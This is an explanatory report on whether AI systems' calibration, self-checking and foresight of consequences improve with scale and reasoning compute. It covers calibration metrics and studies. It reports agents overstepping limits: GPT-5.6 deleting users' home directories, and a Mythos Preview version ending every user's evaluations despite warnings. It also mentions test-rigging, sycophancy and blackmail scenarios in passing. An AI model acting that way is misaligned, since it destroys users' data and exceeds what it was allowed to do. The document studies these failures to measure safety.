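# Whether the safety-relevant skills of AI systems improve with scale and reasoning compute

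## The three skills and the ways of adding compute

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to follow a given text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs to answer questions and write software, and increasingly to work as agents, which run commands on a computer, read the results and continue until they finish a job. Developers mostly describe progress in terms of task skill, meaning how often a model completes the tasks in a test. A model can gain task skill without improving equally at recognizing when it is wrong, checking its own work, or foreseeing what its actions will do. These three abilities matter for safety, and researchers disagree about whether they emerge on their own as developers put more computing power ("compute") into a model.

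### An agent tidies a shared server

Suppose a department asks an agent to clear old files off a server that forty people share. The agent finds 4,000 files that nobody has opened for a year and prepares to delete them.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the agent reports 99% confidence that each of the 4,000 files is unused. If its calibration is good, about 40 of them are still in use, and the department can decide whether that is acceptable. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, about 800 are still in use, and nobody has a reason to check. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) points out that people can judge when to rely on a model's advice only if the model conveys its uncertainty.

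Self-verification is a model's judgement of whether its own output is correct. In this example the output is the list, and an agent that rechecks it might notice that a search for folders ending in "old" also matched one named "threshold".

Consequence-checking means working out what an action will do, and whether anyone can undo it, before taking it. An agent can fail at this even when its list of unused files is right. A file that nobody has opened for a year may hold the key that unlocks the backups, so deleting it could do serious damage. An agent that considered this might move the files to an archive for a month instead, with almost no extra effort.

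The example is realistic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) warns that instructions as plain as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety tests.) In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that most commonly the model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the setting that tells programs where the user's home directory is, and then deleted the home directory itself. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said it mostly happened when users had given the model full access without protective barriers. Printing the path before deleting it would probably have exposed the error.

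### Why a capable agent can do more damage

A weak agent given the server job will often get stuck, and someone will be watching it anyway. Anthropic made the general point in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview by comparing models to mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, and the added danger can outweigh the extra care. Anthropic gives three reasons the same holds for models. A more capable model can cause more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often picks methods that an ordinary user finds hard to understand. And because it usually succeeds, people give it more access and supervise it less.

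One incident in that system card resembles the server example. A researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended every user's similar evaluations as well. Anthropic reports that reckless or destructive actions are rarer in Mythos Preview than in its predecessors, but that the consequences tend to be worse when they occur. Expected damage is roughly the rate of bad actions per task, times the number of tasks, times the harm per bad action. If the rate halves while people hand over ten times as many unsupervised tasks, expected damage rises fivefold even if the harm per bad action stays the same.

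Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) accordingly rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", though it also described the model as apparently the best-aligned the company had released. The rating excludes "honest mistakes" and covers only actions that go against the company's stated principles for the model or are otherwise self-evidently undesirable, so it does not measure the kind of carelessness seen in GPT-5.6. New models also do not always improve in this respect. The later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of behaviour and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

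Human approval is the obvious substitute for the missing skills, and most agent software asks the user before acting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collects cases of agents wiping drives and destroying irreplaceable documents, notes that frequent prompts stall the agent and tire the user into approving. A more useful agent therefore has to do more of the checking itself.

### Three things that "scaling" can mean

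People in the field use "scaling" for several different ways of adding compute, so a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about all of them.

The oldest way to add compute is to train a larger model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, which determine how it continues a text. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters when the prediction is wrong. Model scale is the size of the model and the compute used in pretraining. Much of a model's knowledge of files, backups and server failures comes from this stage, because that knowledge helps it predict text about them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations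 in 2025.

Reasoning effort adds compute while the model works on an answer, without changing its parameters. The model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer, or makes several attempts and compares them, and each additional word requires another round of computation. Researchers also call this test-time compute or inference scaling. Many products let the user turn it up or down. On the server, the same agent at a higher setting might write two pages about the list before it deletes anything, though those pages might not address the right things.

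Reasoning training changes a model's parameters again after pretraining. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes how earlier models learned largely by predicting the next word, which did not explicitly teach them to reason, while newer models go through several further stages designed to teach reasoning. The two dominant methods are reinforcement learning and distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, usually by their final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate worked solutions that a stronger model wrote. Models trained by either method are called reasoning models or thinking models, and OpenAI's o1 counts as the first.

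*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes effort from training by when the money is spent. Effort adds to the cost of every answer, while training costs more beforehand and typically keeps the cost of each answer down. Thinking models also tend to write far more before they answer, so a thinking model differs from its ordinary counterpart in both training and effort. This year's flagship model usually differs from last year's in everything, including safety training. To isolate one cause, an experimenter has to run a single model at several effort settings or compare models of different sizes that went through the same training.

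### Having a skill and using it

An agent might recognise the "threshold" mistake at once if a colleague pointed to it, and yet delete the folder because it never looked. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to tell this failure apart from plain ignorance. Tsui took an error, for instance the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, and put it either in the user's message or in the model's own half-finished reply, with everything else identical. The "blind spot" is then

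blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message).

A model that fixes 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, though newer models have since replaced both several times.

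Lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, since the model corrects the identical error when it appears to come from someone else. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui traces the problem to the examples that developers use to teach models to answer. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that could signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while in two collections written by reasoning models the median example contains 30 and 170 of them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also treats the ability to self-correct as present but suppressed, and observes that the existing remedies work but that their success does not explain why producing a word should make its error harder to detect.

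However, these errors were planted, and some were very easy. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest no matter where they appeared. So models do have some unused ability to catch errors, and getting them to use it sometimes takes little effort, but failure to use it probably accounts for a minority of the errors that reach a user.

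### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect the three skills to improve with general competence because they are part of it. An agent that never notices its own errors tends to fail at long tasks, so training for success on those tasks should also train error-catching. A model that knows more about servers also has more to draw on when it predicts what a deletion will break. One commenter on the forum post *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* wrote, "Sometimes alignment is a capabilities problem". An agent has to work out what the right thing is before it can do it. The lower rate of reckless actions in Mythos Preview fits this view, but Anthropic also adjusted the training at several points with such behaviour in mind, so the lower rate cannot be attributed to greater capability alone.

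The opposite expectation is based on what training rewards. If a checker scores only the final answer, a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded solution, and a confident wrong answer scores no lower than an admission of ignorance. Damage outside the tested folder does not affect the score. On this view, training will teach models to finish tasks, and the safety skills will improve only where finishing a task requires them.

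*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for the second view. The study compared thinking models with ordinary instruction-trained ones, 15 small open models in total, and used GPT-4o to label the behaviours in 15,282 written solutions. Depending on the test, thinking models revised an earlier step in roughly 21–55% of their solutions, against 3–15% for the ordinary models, and expressed doubt in 25–85%, against 4–28%. But their expressed certainty did not match the strength of their reasoning any more often. It matched 66.1% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, against 67.9% for the ordinary models, and 40.9% of the time on a broad knowledge test, against 46.7%.

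Nyandwi and colleagues also found that solutions labelled as having fitting confidence were correct far more often, by about 80 percentage points in text-only models. That figure is somewhat suspect because the labelling model was given the correct answer, so it could easily have marked a confident solution as overconfident just because the answer was wrong. The models tested were also small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the label applies to each solution separately, whereas calibration usually means comparing stated confidence with results over many answers.

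The two expectations differ most clearly when a task can succeed without the skill. Checking helps in a mathematics problem because one wrong step usually spoils the answer. But a system asked to free disk space can succeed by deleting files without checking whether anybody needs them.

### Would better metacognition help?

The forum post explains why the question matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It focuses on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, such as pausing to double-check a piece of logic. According to the post, much of the skill is remembering to do this at the right moment. Written text shows grammar everywhere, reasoning less directly, and how people manage their reasoning even less, so a system that learns from text should learn to manage its reasoning last. The post cites a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared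 people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models and found that the models were capable of useful reasoning behaviors but did not use them spontaneously.

The author infers two benefits from this. Models with better metacognition would produce less "slop", meaning work that is compelling and wrong. This matters a good deal if developers plan to use models for alignment research, where people may be unable to spot the errors. Such models might also behave more consistently, for instance by noticing that rigging a software test contradicts most of their instructions before they rig it. The author concedes that better metacognition would also make a misaligned system more competently misaligned and speed up AI capabilities generally. A commenter adds that training often reinforces slop because people reward agreeable answers, so a model able to catch its errors might still have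 little incentive to do so in conversation. The author largely accepts this, but expects correct answers to matter more in systems that do people's jobs.

Reasoning training also may not supply the missing skills, since it may mostly adjust when a model uses skills it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine thinking models, each paired with the base model it was trained from. They let the base model write the solution. Wherever the thinking model would have continued differently, they used the thinking model's internal state to identify the kind of reasoning step due, and pushed the base model's internal activity in a direction that induces that kind of step. For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model on mathematics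 tests, while steering only around 5–12% of the words. For distilled models, it recovered about 11%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

If that is right, reinforcement learning could teach the server agent better timing, which a model with Tsui's blind spot lacks, as long as the reward depends on the check. But it would not give the agent a habit that pretraining never supplied. The experiment covered only mathematics and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and another commenter on the forum post expected much larger amounts of reasoning training to improve the metacognitive skills themselves.

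## How to tell whether a safety skill keeps pace with task skill

To test whether a safety skill keeps pace with task skill, an experimenter needs a score for the safety skill that does not improve merely because the model gets more answers right. Several common scores, including the best-known ones for calibration, can improve for that reason alone.

### Three scores for confidence

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts a model's answers into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

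ECE = Σ w × |p − q|

Here w is the group's share of all answers, p is its average stated confidence, q is the share of its answers that are right, and Σ adds up the groups. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% confidence in the other half and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, where a perfect score is 0.

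The Brier score dates from 1950 and comes from weather forecasting. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the model's confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. A forecaster who reports anything other than their real belief can expect a worse score, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains. In 1973 Murphy showed that the score splits into parts:

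Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ w(p − q)²
- resolution = Σ w(q − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Here, a is the model's overall accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split as follows. In a group with confidence p, each right answer has a squared error of (1 − p)² and each wrong one has a squared error of p². If a share q of the answers is right, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, the first term gives reliability and the second gives uncertainty minus resolution.

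Reliability penalizes confidence that does not match accuracy, so a lower value is better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) observes that ECE applies the same idea to the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of the squared ones. Resolution rewards sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and it equals the Brier score the model would get by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

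AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that the model reported more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidence levels matters, so a model that reports 51% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one scores 1.

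### How better accuracy can look like better calibration

The table applies these formulas to three invented models. Two report 95% confidence in every answer. The third reports 90% confidence in half its answers and 30% in the rest, and its accuracy in each half exactly matches the confidence it reports.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
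|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| Always 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |
| 90% or 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

A model that always reports 95% confidence provides no information about which of its answers are wrong. But its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.05 when its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, and a developer could present this as a sevenfold improvement in calibration. The third model is much more informative, but its Brier score is worse than that of the uninformative model with 90% accuracy. Higher accuracy can also make ECE worse. A model that always reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0 at 60% accuracy and 0.30 at 90%.

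Real models can come close to the extreme case of constant confidence. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) found that most of the models it tested stated confidence within a narrow range, so their resolution was generally low.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely the Brier score follows accuracy. Across chat models answering MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Brier scores improved with accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%. For root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the reliability term, the correlation was only 20.1%. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is suitable for comparing calibration methods on a single model but misleading across models. An earlier version of their paper had interpreted a slight trend in Brier scores as a sign that calibration might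 worsen as models become more capable.

Calibration error can still have this problem despite the low correlation. In the table, root-mean-square error would also fall from 0.35 to 0.05. The low correlation shows only that the models of the time did not behave like the invented ones.

One safeguard is to report AUROC next to ECE. Another is to compare the Brier score with its own uncertainty term. Both always-95% models fail the Brier check, since 0.3625 is worse than 0.24 and 0.0925 is slightly worse than 0.09. AUROC has a weakness too, because it depends on which questions the test includes. If a test mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, any model that can recognise a hard question will get a high AUROC.

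Poor discrimination is also harder to fix afterwards than poor calibration. In the earlier version of the paper, Ren and colleagues cut the average calibration error from 39% to 18% with temperature tuning, a single adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. But if a model is equally confident in every answer, no such adjustment can reveal which ones are wrong.

### Harmless because careful, or because unable to act

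Tests of behaviour have a related problem, except that here weak task skill can make a model look safe. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight agents that operate smartphones. They collected 700 moments at which the next action matters, such as when a payment page appears while the agent is trying to download a song. At each moment an agent could take the safe action, take the unsafe action, or do nothing relevant. AutoGLM, the weakest agent at ordinary tasks, avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time but took the safe one only 19.0% of the time. Most of the time it did nothing relevant. When the researchers withheld screenshots from some models, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, presumably because the models could no longer find the button.

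Performance on ordinary phone tasks had a correlation of 0.906 with taking any relevant action, but only 0.239 with choosing the safe action among the relevant ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed nearly the same share of ordinary tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%. But when they took a relevant action, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the safe one 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 did so 31.4% of the time.

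A model can get a respectable safety score without making any judgement. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

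### Sorting safety tests by whether capability improves them

*Safetywashing* also examined which safety scores simply follow general capability. In the version presented at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, Ren and colleagues used 24 base models, which had only been pretrained, and 22 chat models, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. They scored each model on 14 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and common sense.

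The capabilities score is calculated from a table of benchmark scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, with all columns put on a common scale. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so much of the variation lies along a single direction, called the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its position along this direction, which is a weighted average of its benchmark scores that gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate with the rest. If A is the rescaled table and v is the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix of its columns, the models' capabilities scores are Av. The capabilities score accounted for 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96.

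Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. A higher safety score always means a safer model. The team analysed base and chat models separately to see where tuning changes the relationship.

| Class | Safety test | Base models | Chat models |
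|---|---|---|---|
| Improves with scale | Recognising invented claims in dialogue (HaluEval) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Improves with scale | Writing truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Improves with tuning | Refusing to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2) | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Improves with tuning | Refusing generally harmful requests (HarmBench) | −0.42 | 0.24 |
| Not solved by scale | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are ambiguous (BBQ) | 0.25 | 0.29 |
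| Not solved by scale | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.91 | −0.87 |

Knowledge of moral concepts also rose with capability among chat models (correlation 0.80). Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer a user prefers, got worse as capability rose (correlation −0.73). Calibration error showed no relation to capability. The study did not directly test self-verification or consequence-checking, so it provides evidence on only one of the three skills, calibration.

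The *Safetywashing* result on power-seeking and ethical violations in text-based games is unreliable. The conference version gives correlations of 0.46 to 0.55 and concludes that such behaviour declines with capability. The revised version gives almost the same numbers with a minus sign, so at least one version must have the direction wrong.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and none had reasoning training. A single number may also be inadequate to summarise capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that different benchmarks rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.809, but concludes that the data don't settle whether capability has one dimension or several.

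In a more recent check, Wang and colleagues compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at multi-step retail service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. In a similar expansion, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, rose from 0.08 to 0.34. So more capable models did not reliably behave more safely in this study either, though the tests again concern misconduct and misuse more than the three skills.

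Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Two safety tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was only 0.02 across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact correlations for Tang's eight phone agents.

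### Comparisons that isolate one cause

Even a large sample of models cannot show which kind of compute matters, because the models differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues found that, among developers with at least four models in the sample, capability correlated positively with safety for some and negatively for others.

To isolate the effect of model scale, an experimenter can compare models of different sizes from one family, with the same training data and later training, at the same reasoning effort. Developers often release such families. The Qwen1.5 chat models in the NeurIPS study, for example, ranged from 1.8 to 110 billion parameters. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale. Ren and colleagues found that smaller Llama 3.1 models sometimes beat larger ones on particular safety tests, while training compute remained closely correlated with capability.

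Running one model at several reasoning-effort settings isolates the effect of effort, except for any influence from how the developer trained the model to respond to the setting. But more effort usually changes accuracy too, and that alone may change the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

To measure the effect of reasoning training, an experimenter should compare a model with the same model before that training. Venhoff's pairs of thinking models and base models come close to this. Thinking models also write more, so the experimenter should limit both models' outputs to the same length or test each model at several lengths.

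Successive product releases meet none of these conditions, because size, default effort and training usually change together, and outsiders can usually vary only the effort. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. This comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because Opus 4.8 belongs to both a higher product tier and a later generation.

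*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Its overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. It measures the last of these with the Brier score, which favours more accurate models, so even the small improvement may be partly an effect of accuracy. The study supports the claim that reliability has lagged in practice, but because it compares releases, it cannot show whether scale, effort or training was responsible.

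### What "keeping pace" could mean

Even a clean comparison doesn't settle which quantities should keep pace with each other. Suppose a department replaces the agent that looks after its server with a better one and gives the new agent five times as much work because it seems dependable. Each error the agent fails to notice costs $100 to repair.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
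| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Errors | 200 | 250 |
| Errors the agent notices | 150 | 125 |
| Share of errors unnoticed | 25% | 50% |
| Cost of unnoticed errors | $5,000 | $12,500 |

The new agent's error rate is a quarter of the old agent's, but the share of its errors that go unnoticed is twice as high. Expected harm would have halved if the department had kept the workload at 1,000 tasks. Because the department increased the workload, expected harm is instead two and a half times as high.

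The share of errors that go unnoticed, which seems the most direct measure of self-verification, depends partly on which errors an agent makes. Suppose an old agent and a new one both catch every obvious error and miss every subtle one. If the old agent made 150 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the new agent made 125 of each, the unnoticed share would rise from 25% to 50% even though both are equally good at catching errors. The generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy a model gains by using its own verdicts to select among its outputs, has the same problem. A fairer test gives both agents the same errors, as Tsui did by planting them, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

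For expected harm, Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score that includes severity:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They leave this score out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average. The formula gives harm per task and so leaves out the workload. It also leaves out the agent's surroundings, which Anthropic includes in its risk reports by estimating separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security.

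The right measure depends on the decision. A researcher asking whether reasoning training improves self-verification should use a fixed set of errors and count how many the model catches. The department needs to know the expected harm at the workload it plans to hand over, which can rise even if the agent catches more of the errors in the researcher's test.

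## Calibration in larger models and with longer reasoning

In 2022, calibration seemed likely to improve as models grew larger. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic models ranging from 0.8 billion to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had pretrained all four in the same way on 850 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the comparison isolates the effect of model scale unusually well.

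The options in each multiple-choice question were labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and a model's confidence in an option was the probability it gave to that letter, not something it stated in words. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the models grew. Accuracy also rose, but tasks with high accuracy were not noticeably better calibrated, so accuracy probably does not explain the whole improvement in calibration.

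The good results depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They also had the models write their own answers and then give the probability that each was true. Larger models were better at this, but they needed several examples in the prompt. Without examples, the probabilities mostly stayed near 50%.

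### Damage from later training

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model based on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 indicated that RLHF harms calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the report as showing that GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.7 on part of the MMLU exam before RLHF (apparently 0.7%, or 0.007 on the scale used here) and poorly calibrated token probabilities afterwards. They attribute the worse calibration to the rewards used in reinforcement learning, which, unlike the Brier score, do not favour honest probabilities.

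Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that a single temperature setting largely fixed the problem on three different tests. Changing the temperature adds no information about which answers are right, so RLHF must have left most of that information in place. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that temperature tuning can't fix.

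People who use commercial reasoning models generally cannot see token probabilities. Newer studies therefore use a different test, in which the model writes its confidence as a percentage. A model could assign well-calibrated probabilities to answer options (A) and (B) and still write "95%" after every answer.

### Newer comparisons of size

When models state their confidence in words, the advantage of size is smaller and less consistent. The models tested in *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) included two ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one had a lower ECE on five of six tests, but by less than 0.01 on two of those five. On graduate-level science questions from SuperGPQA, ECE fell from 0.514 to 0.446 while accuracy rose by only two percentage points, so the larger model must have been somewhat less confident. Discrimination,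 measured by AUROC, rose on four tests and fell on two.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, June 2026) appears to show a much larger effect. The study tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 47 trick questions. One asks whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Without reasoning, the larger model had a reported ECE of 0.035, against 0.044 for the smaller one. The overconfidence gap (average confidence minus accuracy) was 0.155 for the larger model and 0.493 for the smaller one.

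These ECE figures cannot be right. ECE averages absolute gaps, whereas the overconfidence gap averages the same differences with their signs, so that some may cancel. The first number can therefore never be smaller than the second:

ECE = Σ w × |p − q| ≥ |Σ w × (p − q)| = |overconfidence gap|

An ECE of 0.044 is impossible alongside a gap of 0.493. The gaps may still be right, but they do not show that the larger model was more cautious. Adding each gap to that model's accuracy gives its average confidence, which was 98.0% for the larger model (82.5% accuracy) and 95.4% for the smaller one (46.1% accuracy). The larger model was slightly more confident, and its gap was smaller only because it got far more questions right. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, so they differ in more than size.

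On another task, the larger model did worse. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) asked models to predict the confidence label that scientists had given each of 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. On a scale from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high", Llama 3 70B overestimated the scientists' confidence by 0.444 on average, while Llama 3 8B's average error was −0.001. But the 8B model picked the correct label only 41.1% of the time, so its overestimates and underestimates must have largely cancelled out. The task measures how well a model judges the strength of scientific evidence, which is a different skill from knowing when its own answers are wrong.

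### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The most quoted calibration figure for new models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each model is prompted for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model extracts the answer and judges whether it is correct. The score is the root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does.

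In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. They compared each model with a baseline that kept the model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
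| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Calibration error fell from 83% for o1 to 34% for o3, but o3 was not significantly better than the random baseline, and the other three models were significantly worse. Han and colleagues found that o3's stated confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole range and was not strongly related to its accuracy. On an exam that models mostly fail, lower average confidence reduces the error even if the model cannot tell which answers are wrong.

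To see whether o3 had become less confident in general, it was tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that all four models answer almost perfectly. With an accuracy of 96.7%, o3 stated an average confidence of 84% and had a calibration error of 24%, while the other three had errors of 3% or 4%. Adding a request to explain the confidence score cut o3's error to 9%, even though o3 did not give the explanation, so stated confidence depends partly on the wording of the prompt. The models had some sense of difficulty, since all four were less confident on the hard exam than on the easy problems, though for o1 the difference was only seven percentage points.

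These results date from April 2025, and OpenAI has replaced all four models several times since. In newer models, higher accuracy alone can lower the calibration error, as it does in the hypothetical models that always report 95% confidence. For example, a model with o1's average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 60% could have a calibration error of about 33%, slightly lower than o3's.

### Reasoning training on top of the same model

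Zeng and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasoning training can improve stated confidence. They compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained by distillation, and with versions trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning. They also compared DeepSeek-V3 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, although R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. Every model could write up to 32,000 tokens and ended with an answer and a confidence percentage.

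The table shows results for the larger Qwen models and the DeepSeek models on two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
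| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

Higher accuracy explains much, but not all, of the fall in ECE on mathematics. Skywork-32B got fewer problems right than the distilled model it was built from, yet its ECE was lower and its AUROC was much higher, meaning that its confidence scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. The 14-billion-parameter models showed the same progression on AIME, where AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.847 and then to 0.873. Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics also reduced ECE on science questions, so the benefit extended beyond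 the subjects used in that training.

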